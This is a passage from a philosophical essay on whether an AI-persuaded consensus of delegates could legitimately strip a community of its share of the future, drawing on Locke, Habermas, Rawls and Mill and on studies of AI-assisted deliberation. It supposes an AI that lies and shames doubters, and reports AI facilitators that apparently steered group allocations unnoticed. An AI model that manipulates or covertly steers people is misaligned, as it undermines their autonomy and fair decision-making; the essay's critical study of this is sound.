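The true figure would be somewhere in between, but it's hard to say where. Different developers train their models on much of the same text, and the small models in the *SLMJury* experiments mostly made the same mistakes. People who disagree about religion may still share a dislike of C or an interest in dividing up its share. A verdict against C would be more convincing if it came from groups that started out sympathetic to C and had nothing to gain from excluding it. Even that verdict would be weaker evidence if the groups' AIs could have talked them into anything.

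The groups would also have to reach their verdicts before hearing each other's. Otherwise they could start what economists call an information cascade, in which each group sensibly follows the ones before it without revealing its own findings. Coady thinks this is the important truth behind Goldman's principle, although he also defends, with qualifications, relying on how many people agree.

People who have already heard the AI's verdict can still provide some separate evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén compares experts with a doctor who gives a second opinion. The doctor may privately trust a colleague's diagnosis, but the patient wants to know what the doctor concludes from the symptoms and test results alone. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement between experts who judge this way is more reliable than the same agreement between experts who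 defer to each other. Experts can weigh a colleague's arguments and still be independent in this sense, as long as they don't simply take the colleague's word.

An outsider could ask the delegates for a second opinion of this kind, based only on the records they had checked. But delegates who set aside a reliable AI's verdict could each be right less often, and they might find it hard to set aside an argument that had changed how they saw every record. The opinions they wrote down before they met the AI would not have the second problem, and 750 of those did not condemn C.

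## Judging whether the agreement gives a right to act

An outsider who concludes that C is probably intolerable still has to ask whether the delegates may take away C's share. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid what others do, so if the delegates have it, C's members ought to obey them. Legitimacy, in Estlund's sense, means that the process behind a command makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce it. If the delegates had legitimacy but no authority, they could permissibly take C's share, but C's members would have no duty to hand it over.

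Believing that a decision is legitimate doesn't make it legitimate in Estlund's sense. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" only for such beliefs (*Political Legitimacy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). AI may be able to produce these beliefs. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 people all saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other people's experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, found the decisions more legitimate. An AI might similarly persuade C's members that the vote was fair when it wasn't.

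Theories of legitimacy can give different answers in three versions of the settlement case, each ending with 920 votes against C. In the *manipulated version*, the AI lies about C's schools and shames doubters. In the *one-sided version*, an honest AI makes the best case against C, and nobody of similar skill replies. In the *two-sided version*, an equally skilled and honest AI defends C, and 920 delegates still condemn it.

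### Consent

John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. By that standard, how the AI persuaded the delegates hardly matters, because consent has to come from the people who would be subjected to that power. Similarly, if 920 people agree after a fair debate that a stranger should give up a kidney, the stranger still hasn't consented.

C might have promised beforehand to accept the result. In the manipulated version, C could fairly answer that it had promised to accept the delegates' judgment, and that the result did not reflect their judgment. In the one-sided version, whether the promise binds C depends largely on what C knew. If C expected an ordinary debate between people, it never accepted the risk of facing a superhuman opponent alone. The promise binds C most strongly in the two-sided version, if C understood the terms.

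Even then, C's adults may have promised more than they had the right to promise. Locke thought consent could not authorize a government to set aside natural law, the basic moral rules that hold even without a government. It is also doubtful that parents can give up their descendants' future for them, and nearly everyone affected by a permanent exclusion would be someone not yet born.

Some philosophers require less than actual consent. Estlund defends *normative consent*, the view that a refusal may not count if it was wrong to refuse. For example, if a nurse takes charge after a train crash and tells an uninjured passenger to carry bandages, the passenger would be wrong to refuse, so perhaps the nurse has authority over them whether they agree or not. But C's members would be wrong to refuse exclusion only if they really ought to lose their share. The delegates would have to show that they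 ought to, and the number of votes wouldn't make it true. A. John Simmons has a related objection to hypothetical consent. He argues that it might show that an arrangement is morally defensible, but only actual consent gives particular people the right to impose it.

### Equal power

Another reason to respect a vote is that it gives everyone an equal say. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people should have equal shares of effective political power over their society. Equal votes aren't enough for this, because people also need *informational power*, which includes the ability to find, understand, and spread political information. Christiano compares having a vote without understanding to having a car without knowing how to drive it or where to go.

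Christiano's main concern is manipulation. In a simple model, employers learn about law and politics through their work, while employees follow orders and learn little about either. When richer people pay to send targeted messages to less informed people, they can exploit gaps in the recipients' knowledge. Christiano calls this *objective manipulation* when it exploits flaws in people's reasoning and they aren't responsible for being vulnerable. The sender needs to succeed with only a fraction of the audience. This account fits the manipulated version well.

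The idea of informational power also supports an objection to the one-sided version, in which nobody manipulates anyone. Christiano says that where people have equal votes and political rights, differences in political power are essentially differences in informational power. The AI has enormous informational power. It won over at least 89% of the delegates who had not condemned C. If it could do equally well in the other direction, it would win over about 223 of the 250 who had, leaving only 27 condemning C. A single instruction would then determine whether 920 delegates or 27 condemned C, so whoever wrote it would decide the result even though each delegate had one vote.

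That complaint is about how power is arranged and doesn't depend on the AI having treated any delegate badly. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that such structural objections have more force than objections to how one party treats another. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI able to out-persuade experts could concentrate influence among the already powerful.

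Ronald Dworkin distinguished the difference a citizen makes by voting from the difference they make by voting and persuading others, and argued that only the first should be equal. To make everyone equally influential, a society would have to restrain anyone unusually wise or eloquent. This is a good reply to a delegate who resents a colleague's brilliant speech, but it is less convincing when the influence comes from owning a machine that no other delegate can match or answer.

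The two-sided version largely answers the objection, because neither AI's instructions determine the result. But if one company built both AIs, it still had a great deal of control over which considerations the delegates heard.

### Deliberation

For deliberative democrats, a vote matters because of the public reasoning that comes before it. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it after discussing the reasons together. They must agree because of those reasons rather than strike a bargain for their own advantage, and nobody can accept or reject the norm on another person's behalf. C's members are among those concerned, so even a unanimous vote of the delegates would be only part of the agreement Habermas requires.

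An actual consensus is whatever people agree on. A rational consensus is what they would agree on if they heard every relevant contribution and only "the unforced force of the better argument" moved them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas thinks people should judge an argument at three levels: whether the reasons support the conclusion, whether critics have tested it properly, and whether the discussion was open enough to make that test severe. In the manipulated version, the delegates' reasons are false. In the one-sided version, the reasons may be good, but nobody able to test them has tried. The two-sided version does much better by these standards.

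Habermas now thinks that people can treat a debate as a serious test only if they *assume* it meets certain conditions. He considers his earlier description of an ideal discussion that real ones should come close to misleading. A delegate who learns that C's defenders had only ten minutes to speak can no longer assume the debate met those conditions, so they have a reason to reopen the question.

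In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) argues that citizens can improve political outcomes only by changing one another's hearts and minds. The AI changed the delegates' minds, but it isn't a fellow citizen, and many delegates may have just accepted its verdict. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to *politically blind deference*, in which people accept someone's decisions without reason to expect the decisions to match what they would decide after informed reflection. A delegate who trusts the AI because it is usually right may still be deferring blindly in this sense if they don't know whether it shares their values.

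People who freely hand every decision to a dictator aren't governing themselves, so choosing to defer doesn't solve the problem. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to Christiano, Lafont treats not deferring blindly as a minimal condition of self-government. If 600 of the 920 delegates who voted against C deferred blindly, only 320 were governing themselves, well short of a majority.

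Lafont also thinks that people with power owe a justification to those they coerce, even if they are sure they're right. In one of her examples, a mother who forbids her son to eat a vegan diet has to take his arguments seriously, and so risks finding that he is right. The delegates took no such risk in the one-sided version. They took some in the two-sided version, but if only an AI spoke for C, they may never have had to answer anyone who lived there.

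*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes a related distinction between AI that discovers a consensus and AI that generates one. An AI could have helped the 250 original critics of C discover that they had allies, but the other 670 votes did not exist until the AI argued for them.

### Reasons that C could accept

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can endorse as reasonable and rational people. The reasons must be political and not depend on a controversial religion or philosophy of life. Whether a community gets any share of the future is among the most basic political questions, so the case against C would need reasons that C's members could reasonably be expected to accept.

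Evidence that C's children are dying of untreated illness might meet that standard, but the claim that suffering never ennobles anyone would not, because reasonable people disagree about it. Even if an AI persuaded all 1,000 delegates of that claim, with or without an opponent, the claim would still be a poor basis for coercing C. Some of Rawls's successors ask only that reasonable people converge on a decision, each for their own reasons. This doesn't obviously help the delegates, since they would have to show that C's members have some reason of their own to accept exclusion.

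The delegates might answer that C's members aren't reasonable, so their objections don't count. Estlund agrees that some views are *disqualified*, because otherwise nobody could justify anything that Nazis rejected. His examples include the view that one's own race has a right to rule others. But he thinks a view can be mistaken without being disqualified. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, it wouldn't follow that Catholics may coerce atheists for Catholic reasons.

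C is a hard case for this test because it has no wish to rule outsiders, but critics could say that it dominates its children. Either way, the delegates can't dismiss C's objection to being called intolerable by assuming that C is intolerable. The AI also can't disqualify C's view just by persuading people that C is unreasonable. If it could, a sufficiently persuasive AI could remove any group's right to object to anything.

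Estlund also asks why people don't toss a coin instead of voting if fairness is all that matters. A coin toss treats everyone equally, since nobody can change the outcome. He answers that people expect voters' views to be at least somewhat better than chance. But if a coin toss decides which side an AI takes, and the AI can win the vote for either side, the result is no more sensitive to the truth about C than the coin toss is, even though 1,000 people have thought hard and voted.

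### Being right

Joseph Raz thinks that one party normally has authority over another if the second party would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by accepting the first party's directives than by relying on their own judgment. On this view, the number of people who agree with a directive matters only if it shows that following the directive would help in this way.

On this view, the important question is what C's members have reason to do. They have strong reasons not to harm their children. If C's parents are right 60% of the time about whether a practice is harmful, and the delegates are right 85% of the time, the parents might better avoid harming their children by following the delegates' rules for schools. That could give the delegates authority over C's schools. It is much harder to see how taking away C's whole share would help its members do what they already have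 reason to do.

Richard Arneson and Steven Wall judge institutions by how close their results come to an ideal egalitarian distribution, even if this means giving up political equality. Someone who judged the vote purely by its results could accept a correct verdict from manipulated delegates and reject a false one reached after a perfect debate. This seems right if the alternative is leaving children in misery because the process was flawed. But Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that the utilitarian version of this approach offers no argument that would convince the people who lose.

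The delegates also can't tell from it whether their verdict is correct. They could ask what would happen if people regularly acted on agreements like theirs. Suppose such agreements are right 80% of the time and, as before, wrongly excluding a community does 100 units of harm and wrongly waiting does 10. Acting on every agreement would do an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm, while always waiting would do 0.8 × 10 = 8. Someone who cared only about results should therefore refuse to act on these agreements, even though most of them are right.

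The table gives a rough idea of how much the 920 votes would support a right to exclude C on each account.

| Account | Manipulated | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | None, unless C knowingly accepted this process | None, unless C knowingly accepted this process |
| Equal power | None | Little, because one persuader could decide the result | Some, if different groups control the two AIs |
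| Deliberation | None | Little, because nobody tested the case properly | Some, if C's members also took part |
| Public reason | None | None, unless C could reasonably accept the reasons | None, unless C could reasonably accept the reasons |
| Results | Depends on whether exclusion is right | Depends on whether exclusion is right | Depends on whether exclusion is right |

### Why the majority can't agree on C's behalf

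People who lose a vote can usually accept defeat more easily because they still have a say and may win next time. If C loses its share, it may not get another chance. The vote also singles out one community. Rousseau thought that a properly conducted vote shows the losing side that it was mistaken about the common good, but he also thought that the general will must apply to everyone and goes wrong when it is directed at a particular individual or object. A rule that every community must let its children leave would bind the delegates too, whereas excluding C takes nothing from them and frees C's share for others.

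John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that if everyone in the world but one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. The dissenter might be right, or partly right, and even if the dissenter is wrong, people who never have to defend their opinions forget the reasons for them. Persuading another hundred delegates wouldn't weaken any of these arguments.

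If C's share were taken, its members could still publish pamphlets, but they could no longer show how their way of life turns out, which might be the best evidence against the AI's forecasts.

Mill considered a real case that resembles this one. He strongly disapproved of polygamy among the Mormons of Utah, and some of his countrymen wanted to stop it by force. Mill replied that they could send missionaries to preach against it, but that they had no right to use force if the people who suffered from the practice weren't asking for outside help, the community attacked nobody, and dissatisfied members could leave.

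Young children in C can't leave or ask outsiders for help. Under Mill's *harm principle*, a society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and C's children count as others, so Mill would have had good reason to let outsiders protect them. Forethought notes that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups campaigning for themselves, and that some victims can't do this. So C's adults can't settle the question for its children by refusing to change. But protecting the children would not require taking everything from the adults, including those who never harmed a child.

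### When C's own members change their minds

So far only the delegates have changed their minds. Suppose the AI then talks to C's members, and 95% of them reject the old teaching and agree to give up C's share. The members now seem to have given the consent that was missing.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives one reason for doubt. Elster describes *adaptive preferences*, where people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is why. The fox in the fable does this when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Because C's members expect to lose their share of the future, they might likewise decide that they never really wanted it.

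Elster distinguishes this from learning. If the fox could reach the grapes, it might want them again, whereas someone who has learned that they taste bad would still refuse them. The organizers could test for this difference by giving some of C's members a binding guarantee that they will keep their share whatever they believe. If 95% of the members without a guarantee renounce the teaching but only 40% of those with one do, more than half of the renunciations in the group without a guarantee depended on the threat.

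The same idea casts doubt on what C's members believed before. One would expect a community that once could not avoid suffering to teach that suffering ennobles people. The AI might have freed C's members from an adaptive preference instead of giving them one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the history of a belief matters. For Harry Frankfurt, autonomy depends on whether people identify with the desires they act on, not on where those desires came from. On that view, a convert who wholeheartedly endorses their new values is autonomous. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) has a well-known counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who has chosen to devote her life to work. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now identifies with those values as fully as Ann does, but she seems less autonomous.

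In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman suggests asking whether the person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it as it happened. This test is useful for C. Converts in the manipulated version would probably object if they saw how the AI had lied to them, while many in the two-sided version would probably be content with how they were persuaded.

The difficult cases are in between. After a long one-sided conversation, a convert may approve of the whole process because the AI has also changed the standards they judge it by. Their earlier self might have been horrified, but C's upbringing had shaped that self before they were old enough to resist. A test strict enough to discredit the conversion could therefore discredit the original belief too.

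Everyone starts with values they didn't choose, but some people can later question and revise them. Judging people's values by whether they can do this now avoids discrediting everybody's. If converts can still state the case for their old way of life, meet people who hold to it and go back if they choose, there is much less reason to discount their new view.

Even a genuine conversion would do little to support exclusion. If C's members no longer teach that suffering ennobles people, the delegates no longer have a reason to take their share, and the members can use it to live differently. They could choose to give it away, but the delegates would have no right to demand it. And the 95% who converted can't consent for the other 5%, just as the delegates couldn't consent for C.

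### The objection that every consensus is manufactured

The standard applied so far to persuaded consensus may be one that no real agreement has met. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that the popular will seen in politics is mostly a "manufactured will", which politicians and interest groups create much as advertisers create demand. If people had no independent will before anyone persuaded them, it makes little sense to object that an AI replaced it.

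The British campaign against the slave trade is a good example. A small, mostly Quaker committee began organizing in London in 1787. They collected testimony, distributed a diagram of people packed into a slave ship, and helped make a medallion of a kneeling slave fashionable. In 1792, around 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament, which banned the trade in 1807. Britain came to agree that the trade was intolerable partly because skilled campaigners deliberately aroused pity and disgust.

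The Mormon case is more uncomfortable because the pressure went far beyond argument. In 1882, Congress barred polygamists from voting. The authorities imprisoned more than a thousand men, and an 1887 law dissolved the church's corporation and let the government seize much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld that law in May 1890, four months before the church gave up new plural marriages. Yet most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. In another of Forethought's examples, Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War.

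It would be absurd to tell Germans that democracy isn't really theirs, or Mormons that they secretly believe in polygamy. The objection therefore refutes the view that an agreement is worthless because somebody deliberately produced it or it began with pressure. But people's sincere agreement today doesn't show that anyone had a right to apply the pressure. Someone can think that Mormons are better off without polygamy and still think that Congress was wrong to seize their church's property.

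The slave-trade case doesn't support the conclusion the objector needs. Traders already had no right to buy and sell people in 1787, when the campaign had few supporters, so the petitions didn't create the victims' claim to freedom. The petitions helped give Parliament the will to act, and perhaps made its decision more democratic. But the main reason for the ban was what the trade did to the people on the ships. If the case against C is equally strong, it too should rest on what happens to C's children.

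Schumpeter's own theory doesn't help the AI much either. He defined democracy as a competitive struggle for people's votes, which is one of the least demanding definitions. A vote that a single persuader can win for either side doesn't meet even that definition.

### Which differences hold up

Someone who accepts abolition but distrusts the vote against C could point to five differences between the two cases: how many rival persuaders there were, how much room people had to answer back, how much time they had, how evenly matched the two sides were in skill, and what happened to those who disagreed.

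**Rival persuaders.** The abolitionists faced planters and merchants who had money, allies in Parliament and pamphlets of their own, so neither side controlled the result. This difference holds as long as the rivals are independent. Ten copies of one AI would count as one persuader, and so might ten AIs whose developers all wanted part of C's share. Rivalry isn't always necessary, though. A lone doctor who shows a town that its well is poisoned needs no opponent, because anyone can test the water.

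**Opportunity to reply.** Slave traders gave evidence to Parliament, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano could answer them in public. C's members should be able to reply to the delegates in the same way, for the reason Lafont gives, which is that the delegates are about to use force against them. This difference is also a real one, but a formal right to speak isn't enough. If the AI can defeat any reply regardless of its merits, what C's members say may not change any votes.

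The campaign to ban the British slave trade took 20 years, while the AI might win the delegates' agreement in an hour. More time lets people check facts and lets the immediate effect of a conversation wear off. But it helps only if the delegates can use it to hear and check other claims, because 20 years of hearing only one side could be worse than an hour of it. Delay also lets harm continue. British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery during those 20 years.

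Equal skill can't be a strict requirement, since no campaign has had perfectly matched sides. Some abolitionists were far better writers than their opponents, and people don't generally think this made abolition illegitimate. Christiano's principle also allows some inequality if it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have, as when a skilled adviser teaches delegates to read surveys for themselves. A reasonable weaker requirement is that the gap in skill not be so large that the less skilled side would lose even with a much better case.

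**What happened to those who disagreed.** After 1807, defenders of the slave trade could still publish, sit in Parliament and campaign to bring it back. The Mormon church survived, Utah became a state in 1896, and breakaway groups still practice polygamy. If the delegates take everything from C, there may be nobody left who can show the delegates were wrong.

This last difference is the most reliable because it concerns what the majority does with its agreement, which matters even if nobody can find out how the AI persuaded the delegates. A large majority needs the same restraint whether it was won honestly or through manipulation. That restraint doesn't require anyone to tolerate every practice. Britain stopped the traders from buying people but didn't take away the traders' right to argue. Similarly, the delegates could require C to let its children leave and still let C keep its share.

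## Designing a process whose agreement would count

The delegates could combine the earlier checks into one procedure with eight steps. The organizers should publish the procedure in advance and state what each possible result would mean, so that nobody can choose an interpretation after seeing the results.

| Step | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record every delegate's view before any contact with the AIs | Delegates misremembering what they used to think | Some may feel bound by what they wrote |
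| Keep one group away from the AIs | Mistaking the effect of news, or of being asked twice, for the effect of argument | That group hears less about C |
| Assign the rest at random to an AI for exclusion, an AI for toleration, or both | Mistaking an AI's persuasiveness for the strength of its case | Half the delegates hear only one side for a time |
| Hold the AIs to human speed and length | Burying delegates in claims they can't check | Subtle points may not fit |
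| Let C choose its own advocate | A feeble defense | C's leaders may choose someone who hides C's failings |
| Ask again after several months | Counting changes of mind that don't last | C's children wait, and some delegates drop out |
| Vote in secret | Shame and pressure from other delegates | Nobody has to explain their vote to C |
| Make the verdict reviewable | A permanent mistake | C lives with uncertainty, and its critics can keep trying |

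Half the delegates hear only one side, so the organizers can't hold the binding vote right after the conversations. They should question everyone again some months later, let the delegates who heard only one side hear the other, and then hold the vote.

Limiting the speed and length of the AIs' arguments also gives C a wider choice of advocate. Under those limits, AI only tied with the coached debaters, so C could pick a human without an obvious disadvantage. People already follow similar limits on the Stanford platform that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studies, where an automated moderator gives speakers 45-second turns. C's children wouldn't get to choose C's advocate, so they should have their own. The delegates should also hear from both adults who left C and adults who stayed.

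A secret ballot conflicts with the idea that people owe reasons to those they coerce. The delegates could keep their votes secret and still publish a joint statement of reasons, which C could answer before the verdict took effect.

To make the verdict reviewable, the organizers could hold C's share in trust instead of dividing it, leave C enough to live on and argue its case, and let the exclusion lapse after ten years unless new delegates renewed it. But by making a wrongful exclusion less harmful, these safeguards could also lower the confidence delegates need before voting for one. If a wrongful exclusion did 30 units of harm instead of 100, a delegate who puts the harm of waiting at 10 could vote to exclude C at a credence of 0.75 instead of 0.91. If the review then turned out to be a formality, the delegates would have lowered their standard without getting the protection that justified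 it.

### An invented result

Suppose the organizers put 250 delegates in each group and get these results.

| Group | For exclusion before | For exclusion after |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25% | 27% |
| AI for exclusion | 25% | 92% |
| AI for toleration | 25% | 9% |
| Both AIs | 25% | 38% |

The organizers randomly assigned each delegate to an AI, so the 83-point gap in support for exclusion, between 92% and 9%, shows how much the AI they heard affected their votes. The combined total of about 415 votes for exclusion means little because it depends on the size of each group. It would have been about 718 if the organizers had assigned 700 delegates to the AI for exclusion and 100 to each of the other groups.

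It is more useful to compare the delegates who heard both AIs with those who heard neither. The difference is 38% − 27% = 11 points, and its standard error is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 250 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 250) ≈ 0.042

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 3 to 19 points. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, but it could be quite small.

The balance of argument can account for at most eleven points, and only if the advocates were evenly matched. If the AI arguing for exclusion was more persuasive, that might explain the whole difference. The organizers could check by using two AIs and having them swap sides for half of the group. Suppose 50% of delegates favor exclusion when one AI argues for it and 26% when the other does. The average is still 38%, but the choice of AI makes a difference of 24 points, more than twice the original eleven. Swapping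 sides roughly cancels out a difference in skill, but it doesn't correct for a bias against C that both AIs share.

Spending an hour thinking about C might also change some minds, whatever the AIs argued, so a fifth group could spend the same time reading a neutral briefing.

C's critics might point out that the AI arguing for exclusion did better than the AI arguing for toleration. In the group without AI, 27% favored exclusion. The AI for exclusion raised this to 92%, which is 89% of the possible increase, while the AI for toleration lowered it to 9%, which is 67% of the possible decrease. But this may just be because a story about one suffering child is easier to tell than the case for letting people live as they choose.

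The average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Support could have risen from 25% to 38% because 13% of the group came to favor exclusion and nobody stopped favoring it, or because 33% came to favor it and 20% stopped. The second pattern would suggest that many delegates had no settled view. The delegates' original answers would show which had happened. *Beyond Polarization* makes similar distinctions. It separately measures whether people changed places relative to each other, whether the group's opinions became less spread out, and whether people with extreme views softened them.

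Even a real 11-point effect would not show that exclusion is right. Of the delegates who heard both sides, 62% still didn't favor it. To treat the shift as evidence, an outsider would need to know how often fair debates move people toward the right answer on moral questions, and nobody has measured that. If debates do so 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a credence of 0.3 that C is intolerable to only 0.39. However strong the evidence, it wouldn't by itself give the delegates a right to take C's share.

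The difference might also fade. If only 14% of each effect remained after some months, as in the experiments on British policy, support for exclusion would be about 36% among those who had heard only the AI arguing for exclusion and between 28% and 29% among those who had heard both. The organizers would need nearly 7,000 people in each group to have even a 50% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference. It would be strange to exclude a community because of a view that most converts no longer held, although fading wouldn't prove that the arguments were bad, since people forget good reasons too.

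### What deliberative polls already do

Parts of this procedure date back to at least the 1980s, when the political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* at Stanford to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, the organizers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

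One of the best-known examples took place in Dallas in September 2019. According to NORC's *America in One Room*, 523 registered voters spent a weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They had filled in a questionnaire before seeing or discussing anything. PolicyEd reports that a control group of 844 people stayed at home. Fishkin told Salon, in *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019), that the control group barely moved while the participants "changed dramatically". About a year later, Bradburn and colleagues still found significant differences in both voting intentions and actual votes. A weekend of discussion may therefore have more lasting effects than a 14-minute chat, although votes and ratings of policies aren't directly comparable.

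These polls record people's views beforehand, include a control group and sometimes question people again much later. But in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compare one deliberating group with one control group, so their design can't show how far a different briefing would have moved the participants. If someone slanted the briefing on C, the participants' views would change and the control group's wouldn't, just as in a poll with a fair briefing. The settlement case includes one-sided groups to measure how far a slanted briefing can move people.

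A process without AI would still involve persuasion. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom in the small groups at a national deliberative event. Well-justified arguments that participants made directly to one another consistently predicted changes of opinion, and persuasion between individuals explained more of the change than learning about the issues did. Unlike in the AI's campaign against C, the persuasion came from many people with different aims and ordinary human abilities.

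*DeliberationBench* uses the results of deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI's influence on people's views. If a deliberative poll on C without any AI ended with 36% for exclusion, the 38% among delegates who heard both AIs would be close to that result, while the 92% would be far above it. This comparison is useful, but any bias in the poll's briefing would also bias the standard.

### The Habermas Machine

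An AI can also help a group deliberate without arguing for a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that drafts statements a divided group might accept.

The system works like a mediator who meets each party privately. About five people each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule uses these predictions to choose the best ones. The participants rank those, write criticisms of the winner, and then rank new drafts that take the criticisms into account. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

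The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals.

The process also reduced disagreement. Within groups, the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. However, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be this kind of mediation and not the AI.

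Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the statements reflected minority views. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statement and about 36% after the criticisms. Participants' own views still moved toward the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

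*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minorities have this influence only on average, and proposes a voting rule that would guarantee it. Even guaranteed proportional influence might not be enough for C. If C's members were 1% of the participants, they would get 1% of the weight on a question that affects them far more than anyone else.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. After three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts, but their estimate leaned toward such an effect, and the test covered too few discussions to rule out a modest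 one. The assembly also had no expert testimony, which the delegates would need because most of them know little about C.

For C, this process is attractive mainly because it can find compromises that a yes-or-no vote hides. Critics and defenders might all accept a statement that C keeps its share if its children may leave at 12 and inspectors may visit its schools. That wouldn't settle whether C is intolerable, but it might make the question less urgent.

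### Criticisms of the machine

Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that participants never argue with each other. They privately write two short texts and rank two sets of statements, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The system also treats agreement as the goal and has no way to conclude that two positions are irreconcilable. A delegate who thinks C's schools are torture chambers and a parent who thinks they are holy may have no common ground worth finding.

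Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises related doubts about what kind of agreement such a system produces and whose moral views it includes. Habermas seems to agree with the critics. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he thinks the researchers misunderstood his theory and used his name for publicity.

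In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that private participation has an advantage too, because people may be more candid when nobody else knows what they wrote. This is also a reason for secret ballots. They accept that people who never meet have less chance to build trust and empathy. They also acknowledge that the model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, especially people who don't write in standard English, and that statements for large groups may become too bland to mean much.

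For large groups, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. But if C had 80 defenders spread evenly among the delegates, no table would have more than one of them, and their view might disappear in the first round.

### Later trials of AI-assisted deliberation

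Later trials suggest that even an AI that doesn't argue for any option can influence a decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Their most common reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed that people took part more equally.

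The facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. Parisi and colleagues found the steering in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. If an AI chair shifted votes on C by 5.5 points, that shift would account for half of the 11-point difference, and the delegates might still praise the chair's fairness.

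In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it in a group. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed about one and a half times as much as in the groups that converged least. Opinions moved in the same overall direction with or without the AI, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the AI wasn't steering people.

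Narrower uses of AI look safer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* describes a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which an AI suggested ways to rephrase messages in partisan conversations. People understood each other better, and their views on policy didn't shift. C's members could use similar help to answer the delegates in their own words. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) covers 50 cases from 22 countries and finds that the most common official uses are also modest: analyzing comments, answering questions and translating.

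A more ambitious proposal is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, as the platform in *Habermolt* (2026) does. This saves people time, but the agents could agree to exclude C without any delegate having thought about it.

Using AI may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was helping to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics refused to serve as delegates, the remaining delegates might be unusually ready to trust the AI's case against C.

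### How the procedure could fail

**Delegates consult other AIs.** Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Over several months, the organizers couldn't stop delegates in the group without AI from using chatbots too. Suppose 10% of that group secretly consulted a chatbot as persuasive as the AI for exclusion, and 92% of those delegates ended up condemning C. If 27% of the whole group condemned C, then only about 20% of the other delegates did, and the real effect of hearing both sides would be 18 points instead of 11. If the chatbot had favored toleration instead, the real effect would be about 9 points. The organizers should ask delegates, anonymously, what they consulted and which way it leaned.

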